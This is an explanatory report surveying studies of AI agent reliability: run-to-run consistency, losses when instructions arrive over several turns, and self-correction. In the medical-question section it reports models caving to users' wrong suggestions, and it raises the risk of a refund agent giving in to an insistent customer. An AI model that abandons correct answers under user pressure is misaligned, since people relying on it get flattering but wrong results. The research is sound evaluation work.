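Astra's failures cluster in certain tasks. Over three attempts at each task, it passed 48.8% of tasks every time, failed about a quarter every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 26%, so it passed 75.1% at least once. If it had an independent 62.5% chance of passing on each attempt, it would pass 24.4% of tasks all three times and 94.7% at least once.

Dividing pass^3 by pass@3 gives the share of tasks an agent solved every time, out of those it solved at least once in three attempts. This share is 65% for Astra, the strongest model, and 46% for the average. Astra was therefore more consistent on the tasks it could solve, but it still failed about a third of them at least once.

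Part of this advantage is arithmetic, since an agent with a higher success rate will, on average, succeed more times in a row. The last column of the next table adjusts for this by placing each model's pass^3 on a scale from 0%, where the model is equally likely to pass every task, to 100%, where it always passes the same tasks and always fails the others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 with the same chance on every task | Position between the extremes |
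|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 23.7% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 23.1% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.2% | 64% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 10.6% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 10.4% | 52% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 6.3% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.7% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 39% |
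| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 40% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 4.4% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 43% |

The four strongest models are more consistent from run to run than their higher success rates alone would explain. The other eight show no clear trend. Luna, the weakest model, is about as consistent, given its success rate, as Muse Wonder Full, which passes more than twice as often. With 100 tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

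The table also shows that models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full have nearly the same pass@1, but Opus succeeds three times in a row on 29.4% of tasks and Muse on 26.0%. The harness can make a larger difference. Gemini 4 Carbon had a pass@1 of about 54% in both Pi and Claude Code, but its pass^3 was 41.7% in Pi and 33.3% in Claude Code.

### What the harness changed

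Koc and colleagues found that, among the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass@1. Differences between harnesses accounted for 0.36%, and particular pairings of model and harness, together with chance, accounted for 4.0%.

The model's share is so large partly because the comparison includes some very weak models. Among the five best models, the model's share was 65.6% and the harness's was 16.5%. A harness can also help one model and hurt another, which leaves its average unchanged. With Claude Code, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its average, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly above its own. These percentages therefore don't remove the need to test the particular model and harness that a shop plans to use.

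They also describe average success, so they can't show how much the harness affects consistency. For Astra, the difference between Codex and Claude Code was 9 points on pass@1 but 17 on pass^3.

An agent's total score can be steady even when its results on individual tasks are not. Across the three attempts, the score of a typical combination had a standard deviation of only 2.0 points, because tasks that went from success to failure were largely offset by tasks that went from failure to success. A tester who repeats a benchmark and gets nearly the same total has confirmed the average, but individual customers may still get different answers.

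### The right restaurant and the wrong grade

In one ShellBench task, the agent must find a restaurant where a group of four can eat after work. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that someone has hired it for the evening. Another has a table only at its more distant branch. The agent must choose a place that everyone can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files it relied on for the budget and timing.

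Measured consistency can depend heavily on what the grader requires. Of 531 runs, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files. If every run had the same chance of success, three runs in a row would all choose the right restaurant 95% of the time, but all three would pass the full test only 2% of the time.

The requirement is fair, because the user had asked for the exact files. Still, someone deciding what to have for dinner would be happy with most of the failed answers, though an accountant who has to justify a payment might not be. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information, Astra's pass@1 rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and Luna's from 18.8% to 38.4%. So some of the weaker models' failures came from incomplete answers rather than wrong ones.

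The judge adds some inconsistency of its own. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks and agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of individual criteria. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, acknowledges that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge, which graded each run once. For example, if the judge wrongly failed 5% of good work, an agent that did a task perfectly three times would get three passes only 86% of the time.

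### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of this variation. The agents operated a desktop computer in OSWorld, where scripts check the result. GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten, so on about 42% of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

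The researchers tested three possible causes by changing one thing at a time and running each task three times.

The first was randomness, which they removed from three small open models by having each model always choose its most likely next word and by preventing other requests on the same server from affecting the calculation. This raised pass^3, the share of tasks a model completes in all three runs, from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. For all three models, pass^3 was still below the average success rate, so some variation remained. Making the model follow one fixed plan did not consistently help either.

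Small differences in the computer's state can also affect an agent. After cosmetic changes to the screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

The second cause was unclear instructions. An agent may interpret a vague request in a reasonable way that the grading script doesn't accept, and choose a different interpretation next time. The third was planning, because an agent may choose a dependable method in one run and a fragile one in another. To test this, the researchers gave the agent a plan based on what had worked and failed in its earlier runs, and then refined the plan once. These are the pass^3 scores for the three stronger models:

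| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 61.2% | 45.4% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 67.3% | 57.6% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a refined plan | 66.2% | 65.1% | 42.4% |
| Up to five retries without specific feedback | 66.8% | 55.7% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries with specific feedback | 70.6% | 63.2% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions alone raised GPT-5's score by 12 points, and they helped the other two models too. But the researchers could see the grading script when they wrote the instructions, so some of the gain came from telling the agent how its work would be graded. The plans also relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, and they helped GPT-5 much more than Claude. In the last row, a simulated user used information from the grader to explain what was wrong after each failure. Few real customers could do that, although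 many could clarify what they meant if asked.

For a refund desk, this suggests checking the written policy before blaming the model. If the policy doesn't specify what to do when a customer paid with two cards, both an agent and the staff may handle such orders differently each time.

The results also agree with ShellBench that stronger models are generally more repeatable. This held even after allowing for their higher success rates. Pass^3 can be placed on a scale where 0% means a model has the same chance of success on every task and 100% means it succeeds on the same tasks in every run. With the original instructions and settings, Claude was at 75%, GPT-5 at 68%, Kimi at 60%, and the three small models between 53% and 64%.

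On much harder work, the best run can be very different from a typical one. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave a GPT-5 agent five research problems from recent papers, with the papers' own solutions removed. The agent attempted each problem three times and improved on the existing methods it had been given in only one of the 15 runs. In that run it also beat the paper's solution. A demonstration of that run alone would be very misleading. GPT-5 is a 2025 model and five problems are few, so the 1-in-15 rate is weak evidence about current systems.

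### Longer work and "incoherence"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question. When a model goes wrong, does it go wrong in the same way each time? They divided its error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same, as when a model keeps choosing one wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes between runs. They then defined

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

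A value of 0 means the errors are always the same, and a value of 1 means they are all inconsistent. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The tasks included science questions and software repairs.

Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To reduce this effect, the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was more incoherent but about as accurate. This still doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, because a model may run for longer once its reasoning has gone wrong. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the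 paper's conclusion is right.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were also less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Combining several answers and allowing more reasoning each reduced incoherence.

A better model can score as more incoherent in these results even if it is less erratic, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose an old model has an error of 40, of which 10 is variance, and a new one has an error of 10, of which 5 is variance. The new model has half the variance, but its incoherence has doubled from 25% to 50%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection with a more extreme example, in which both parts of the error are tiny but nearly all of it is variance,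 and adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent.

The problem is especially clear with pass-or-fail grading. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, so the agent's incoherence on that test is its success rate. Hägele and colleagues grade software repairs by the tests that the code passes, using squared error. On any one test, an agent that passes 90% of the time is therefore nine times as "incoherent" as one that passes 10% of the time.

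### One set of runs, several answers

ShellBench publishes enough figures to calculate most of these measures for the same runs. It doesn't report pass@3 for GPT-6 Luna, but Luna's other two scores limit what it could be.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Average of all combinations | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^3 | 48.8% | 28.2% | 8.5% |
| Tasks with mixed results in three attempts | 26% | 33% | 15–31% |
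| Chance that two attempts disagree | 18% | 22% | 10–21% |
| Outcome consistency, corrected for the small number of attempts | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.59–0.79 |
| Error-incoherence | 23% | 20% | 6–13% |

Astra and Luna compare differently on three measures of the same runs. Pass^3, which counts only repeated success, is nearly six times as high for Astra as for Luna. Outcome consistency also counts repeated failure, and on that measure Luna could be better than Astra or slightly worse. Error-incoherence describes the errors regardless of how many there are. On that measure, Luna is clearly the most coherent of the three columns, because most of its errors are on tasks that it fails every time.

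The choice of measure therefore explains much of the apparent conflict between the Princeton finding about small models and the ShellBench results. It may not explain all of it, since the studies used different models and tasks, and larger models may try a wider range of methods. In both studies, success in one run was a poor guide to success in several, even for the best models tested.

A shop can first compare agents by pass^k on its own cases, then use agreement between runs to find the kinds of case that the chosen agent fails every time.

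## Why do models do worse when the same task is spread over several turns?

Customers rarely give all the facts in their first message. A customer might ask to return something, then name the item, and three messages later mention having paid with two cards. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse models do when the same instruction arrives in pieces like this rather than all at once.

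### One problem in five messages

The researchers started from existing test questions. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. A language model split this into five pieces: the question itself, the fact that Jay is preparing for a fight with his sister, his speed, the target of 60, and the melting. It reworded each piece as something a person might type, and the researchers checked and edited the results by hand.

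The first turn always contains the question. GPT-4o-mini then plays the user and reveals at most one more piece of the instruction per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The software marks each answer the model offers, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. Only the model's best attempt counts, so it gets several chances in a split conversation but only one when it receives the complete instruction.

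In an invented conversation that uses the real pieces, the user mentions the melting last. After four messages, the model has been told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, so it answers three hours. The user then adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, which is 8 an hour. A model that starts again subtracts 8 from 20, gets 12 an hour, and correctly answers five hours. A model that keeps its first answer may calculate that 24 snowballs will melt in those three hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and answer 4.2 hours. This is wrong because more snowballs will melt during the extra 1.2 hours. The model has every fact it needs by then, but it adjusts its earlier answer when it should start again.

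As a control, the researchers also gave models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. If the rewording had lost information, models would have done badly on the list too. Their score on the list was 95.1% of their score on the original instruction, so rewording explains little of the loss.

### What 15 models lost

The experiment used about 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about 20 documents with citations. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Splitting the instruction lowered a model's score by 39% on average.

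Laban and colleagues divided this loss into two parts. A model's aptitude on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its ten scores, which is close to its best case. Its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile, or roughly between its best and worst cases. These are results for five of the models, from the tables and charts in the conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. Each cell gives the figure for the complete instruction and then for the split one:

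| Model | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 25 | 65 → 59 | 49 → 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66 → 38 | 75 → 62 | 20 → 49 |
| o3 | 70 → 43 | 79 → 68 | 21 → 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 → 49 | 82 → 71 | 14 → 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 → 47 | 83 → 71 | 13 → 50 |

Across all 15 models, aptitude fell by about 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. The near-worst score on an instruction dropped from an average of 53 to 15.

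The researchers conclude that models become less reliable rather than less able. The results fit that conclusion, but the way aptitude and unreliability are defined also favors it. Four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. On those, a model that succeeds in anything from two to eight of its ten attempts gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If it drops from ten successes to eight, its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100 while its aptitude stays at 100. A modest, uniform fall in the chance of success would therefore also show up mainly as unreliability. It is safer to say that models could still do most of these tasks when the instructions were spread over several turns, but could no longer do them every time.

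Stronger models held up only slightly better when instructions were split over several turns. The five models with the highest scores on complete instructions kept 62% of their score on average, and the five with the lowest kept 57%. The stronger models usually lost more points because they started higher, though they still finished ahead. They were also more reliable with complete instructions, but this advantage nearly disappeared with split ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability was about a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's with complete instructions and almost equal to it with split ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

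### Why an early answer does lasting damage

In the Python and maths tasks, models scored higher when they waited longer before first offering an answer. They averaged 30.9 when they first answered in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Some of this gap may arise because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the researchers counted only the turns that took place, a first answer that was correct would always fall in the last fifth.

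Other signs are harder to explain away. Correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from complete instructions, which suggests that the models kept adding to old drafts. In the summaries, models cited documents from the middle of the conversation less often. By the eighth turn, 20% of their citations went to documents from the latest message and 13% to those from the first, but 8% each to those from the second and third.

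The loss also depends on the task. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a document to translate two sentences per turn, neither model did clearly worse. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the melting changes Jay's whole answer. A refund case is usually more like Jay's problem. If the customer mentions late in the conversation that the item was a gift, the agent may have to reconsider who gets the money.

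### Restating the conversation

If models do worse because information is scattered over several messages, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways, using two models and four of the tasks. In one version, the user repeated all earlier pieces with every new one. In the other, the user added a final message that said the earlier answers were wrong, listed every piece and asked for another try.

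| | Complete | List in one message | Split | Split, repeated every turn | Split, with a final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

The final list recovered about half of the loss. Repeating everything each turn recovered 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini, but it is more realistic because nobody at a refund desk knows which message will be the last.

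GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the list of facts opened the conversation and 76.6 when it came at the end, even though the model had already had several attempts by then. Both times, a single message contained all the same facts, but the later list followed a conversation that included the model's own wrong answers, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Similarly, in the running-sum experiment, earlier errors in the history lowered later accuracy.

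It also supports the researchers' advice that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

Lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in split conversations. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability in split conversations fell only when the simulated user's temperature was lowered too. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave out details and that it could ask for them raised its average score by about one point.

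*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) tests a more elaborate form of restatement. Its software scores each earlier message for relevance and shows the model the marked-up history at the last turn. This beat the plain split conversation in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, by up to 37.7%. But the plain conversation restates nothing, so the comparison doesn't show whether the relevance marks help more than restating alone.

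### Do newer models still lose their way?

All 15 models are now old. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had rerun the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python, where the improvement was largest.

Other replications also found losses, though not in every comparison. *SCB* (2026) tested spoken conversations. GPT-4o Realtime scored 81.6% when given the pieces as a list, 76.6% when they came one at a time, and 70.0% on the original instruction, so whether splitting the task hurt it depends on whether the baseline is the list or the original instruction. A Gemini voice model had the best score on complete instructions, 85.0%, but fell to 55.0% when the pieces came one at a time, so choosing by the first score would have meant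 choosing the worse system for conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used questions that require combining several facts, and found a loss whether or not the model could look up documents. Llama 3.3 70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points on complete questions but had no lead in conversation.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real threads of patients' questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost about twice as many points but still scored higher on the later questions. These results are weaker evidence that the conversation itself lowers scores, because the follow-ups are different questions and may be harder.

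The newest models in these tests date from early 2026, two or three generations behind the leading models of December. Newer models tend to lose less performance when a task is spread over several turns, but the improvement was slow at the last measurement.

### Is it a misunderstanding?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They argue that models can do these tasks but misread what the user means. Answering early is sensible for a model trained to be helpful, since most people prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions. But when the simulated user moves on to the next piece of the task without objecting, the model treats this as approval of its guess, when the user was in fact adding a correction.

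A short message can mean many different things, and a model without other evidence will assume what an average user would mean. Liu and colleagues also argue that neither size nor training can close the gap, because a larger or better-trained model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants. They say the model needs a record of how the particular user expresses things.

Their remedy puts a second use of a language model, the mediator, between the user and the model that does the work. The mediator reads the conversation so far and rewrites it as one complete request, and the working model answers that request. To guide the mediator, another model compares failed conversations with the complete instructions behind them and writes a few rules. The researchers used five examples per task for this, and tested the result on four tasks with five runs each:

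| | Complete | Split | Split, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper gives 92.7% for GPT-5.2 on complete instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. Runs also agreed with one another more often, though still less than with complete instructions. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation reached only 54.7%, and Mem0, a tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user, reached only 56.5%. So the model has to work out what the facts mean together, as well as have access to them.

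These results support the milder claim. A model that fails in a split conversation can often do the same task from a good restatement, and a language model can write that restatement. But the experiment hardly tests the claim about individual users, because one program plays every user and there are no personal habits to learn. The example rules that Liu and colleagues print are general, such as keeping every number the user gave and ignoring what the AI said. These resemble Laban's advice to consolidate and start afresh, and much of the benefit may come from keeping the old answers out of the working model's context.

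The theoretical argument that the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's wishes also has a gap. It is true in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has revealed every piece of that information, and models do well when they see the same pieces in a list.

Training can also close most of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, without using any user's history. They first taught each model to hold back or ask while facts were missing. They then trained it to give the same final answer in the split conversation as it would give to the list. On school maths problems, this recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, level with its score on the list before training. After a little more training on answer format, the models also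 recovered most of the loss on database queries and tool calls.

Instructing the same models to wait until they had every value helped two of them and hurt the other three. Models can also wait too long. Before training, 5% to 22% of split conversations ended without an answer, even though the user had supplied everything. After training, no model did this more than 3.3% of the time.

Liu and colleagues shift the problem to a mediator but don't solve it. They are right that the difficulty lies less in doing the task than in working out what the task has become. But a refund desk has to do both, and a failure at either can give a customer the wrong refund. If the shop adds a mediator, it should test the mediator and the model together, since the pair still scored 13 to 19 points below the score on complete instructions.

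The two teams also disagree about real users. Laban expects larger losses than in simulation when users change their minds, while Liu's account suggests smaller losses when users correct the agent as soon as it goes wrong. Real users do both, so the simulated losses could be too high or too low.

### When the model knows the question from the start

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models a whole medical question in the first message and held back only some of the possible answers. They still found that performance fell, and missing facts can't explain the drop. The questions came from two sets of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and from difficult real cases in the JAMA medical journals.

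A model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. In each later turn, the user offered another wrong answer and asked whether the model wanted to stick or switch. One wrong switch at any point counted as failure. In a second version, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model had to choose "none of the above" and keep to it, which they call abstention. A third version had two turns. After a model had correctly abstained, the user suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. These are the results on the journal cases:

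| | Correct with all options at once | Kept the right answer to the end | Kept abstaining to the end | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 19.2% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 25.8% | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
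| Average of 17 models | 52.5% | 38.9% | 19.8% | 47.7% | 70.6% |

Average accuracy fell by 13.5 points here, and by 16 to 17 points on the exam questions. Guo and colleagues call this drop the conversation tax. Each turn, like each step in any chain, is another chance to fail, so a model can abandon the right answer even if it would have picked it from the full list of options.

Three Qwen 3 models, however, account for more than half of the average loss on every benchmark. They finished with about 13% on two benchmarks and 6% on the third, almost exactly what coin tosses would give over three two-way choices (12.5%) and four (6.25%). The format may have confused them, in which case their scores are weak evidence about giving in to a user. Without these three, the average loss on the journal cases would be about 7 points.

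The same is true of blind switching, the researchers' term for accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. The three Qwen models and some very small ones did this. Most of the others accepted right suggestions much more often than wrong ones, though many still accepted wrong ones far too often. GPT-4o accepted the right answer 94% of the time and a wrong one 53% of the time.

The paper reports that abstention fell even more than accuracy, by 32 to 37 points on average. That comparison is doubtful because the paper's tables give each model the same starting score for abstention as for accuracy on every benchmark, which looks like a copying error. The final abstention rates are low, and they don't depend on the starting scores. All the models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better in ordinary use.

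GPT-5.2 rarely abandoned a correct answer, losing at most 2.5 points on any benchmark. In this respect, a stronger model clearly coped better with conversation. But on the journal cases, it stuck with "none of the above" to the end only about half the time. A refund agent faces a similar situation when the policy forbids a refund and the customer proposes one exception after another. A test in which the customer asks only once would miss most of the risk that the agent gives in.

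## Do more capable models notice and repair their own mistakes?

An agent that opens the wrong order, or gives in to an insistent customer, can still fix the mistake before it closes the case. The repair formula showed that a model good at repairing its mistakes can outperform a more accurate one, but the repair rates in that example were invented. Measured rates vary greatly, depending mostly on whether something outside the model signals an error.

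### Four steps

Suppose a refund agent has opened the wrong order and is about to refund $45 when the customer is owed $54. To correct itself, it has to notice that something is wrong, trace the problem to the order, and fix it, all without changing the parts of the case that were already right. Each step has its own measure:

| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| Detect the error | Share of wrong answers the model flags, set against the share of right answers it also flags |
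| Locate it | Share of wrong answers for which the model names the first wrong step |
| Repair it | Share of wrong answers that become right (the repair rate) |
| Leave correct work alone | Share of right answers that become wrong (the spoil rate) |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When it reviews its answers, it corrects 5 of the 20 wrong ones (25%) but changes 6 of the 80 right ones (7.5%) to wrong ones. Its score falls from 80 to 79, even though the rate at which it corrects wrong answers is more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

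If a model has accuracy a, and on a second look corrects a fraction r of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of its right ones, its score changes by (1 − a)r − as. The second look helps only when s is below r(1 − a)/a, a limit that falls as accuracy rises. If the model corrects 25% of its wrong answers, the limit is 6.25% at 80% accuracy and 1.3% at 95%.

### Rereading without new evidence

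In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to revise their answers without outside feedback, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. The models struggled to improve their answers to reasoning questions and sometimes made them worse. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) used four models and six datasets to argue in response that intrinsic self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero.

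Later results depend on the task. *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, had five models without built-in reasoning review their own answers. The models improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported a problem that didn't exist.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, got better results from more recent models, especially on SAT. These are logic puzzles in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions all hold. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH, by contrast, is a varied set of hard reasoning questions. The rates below, calculated from the paper's counts, are for SAT and for the BBEH questions without answer options:

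| Model | SAT: right at first | SAT: repaired | SAT: spoiled | BBEH: right at first | BBEH: repaired | BBEH: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 6% | 17% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 0.7% | 38% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 29% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 0.5% | 35% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 100% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 0.5% |

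On the puzzles, models that were more accurate at first tended to repair more, although Gemini 3 Pro had very few errors to repair. On BBEH, it repaired a smaller share of its errors than any other model, but its score still rose slightly because it changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones.

Gemini 3 Pro's low repair rate doesn't mean it is worse at repair. The questions it got wrong are probably harder than the ones a weak model got wrong. Stav and colleagues also suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards their first answer. A fair comparison would give both models the same mistakes to repair.

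*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors, but this finding has the same problem. Three older models each answered 500 school maths problems. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right and repaired 5 of its 30 errors, or 16.7%. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku got about 66% and 70% right and repaired 26.8% and 29.1% of their errors. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak models make arithmetic mistakes. That is plausible, but DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35% and includes the other two models' rates. DeepSeek would also finish with only 25 of its original errors uncorrected, compared with 123 for GPT-3.5 and 105 for Claude 3 Haiku.

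When Li measured the steps separately, Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong but repaired 29%, presumably because it sometimes solved the problem correctly on a second try. GPT-3.5 recognized 82%, but Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so GPT-3.5 may simply have tended to label any answer wrong. When given their own guess about where the error was, GPT-3.5 and Claude repaired roughly half as many answers as without it, so a bad guess about the location may be worse than none.

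### The same error in someone else's text

A model may fail to fix an error because it lacks the knowledge to, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In the simplest kind of case, the error is answering 3 to 1 + 1. The model corrects this when it is in the user's message, but when it is at the start of the model's own reply, the model may end the reply without correcting it.

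The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's success rate when the same errors appear in its own text instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 28/80). The average for 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%.

Size did little to remove this blind spot. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 models with 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters reached the right answer after an error in their own text 12%, 5% and 33% of the time. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised those rates to 87%, 79% and 86%, about as high as with reasoning switched on. So these models could already fix most of the errors. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, which agrees with the running-sum experiment, where thinking models kept their accuracy after earlier mistakes.

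Tsui inserted these errors, and they are often more obvious than the ones models make. When text containing models' own uncorrected errors appeared to come from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those errors. Moving a draft into a fresh conversation for review is easy, but it won't expose most of the errors the model missed the first time.

Reasoning models still don't get much from checking a finished answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on five sets of maths problems and marked each point where the written reasoning reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the reflection after such a point didn't change the answer, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

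A good checker should confirm right answers, so the 90% isn't a fault in itself. The method also misses mistakes that a model catches before it reaches an answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without reasoning training can recover from errors inserted partway through their reasoning. But *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found recovery harder when the first step was wrong, and *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that checks after the answer in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ mostly repeated the earlier reasoning. A refund agent that misreads the policy at the start may therefore check its decision against the same misreading.

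### When a tool reports the failure

A failed test, an error message or a customer's objection can reveal a mistake that the model hasn't noticed. Error messages from tools are usually accurate, but a customer may be wrong, so objections are the least dependable of the three. GPT-4o accepted about half the wrong suggestions in the medical conversations.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, tested how well agents cope with such messages. Their benchmark has 300 tasks: 161 general ones that use services such as email, calendars and inventory, 101 with images, video or documents, and 38 consultations with a simulated user. Software records every tool call and the final state of the files and services. Each run gets

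score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery),

where safety drops to 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action. Recovery is the share of tools that worked again for the agent after returning an error. If no tool fails, recovery is 1. A run passes with a score of at least 0.75.

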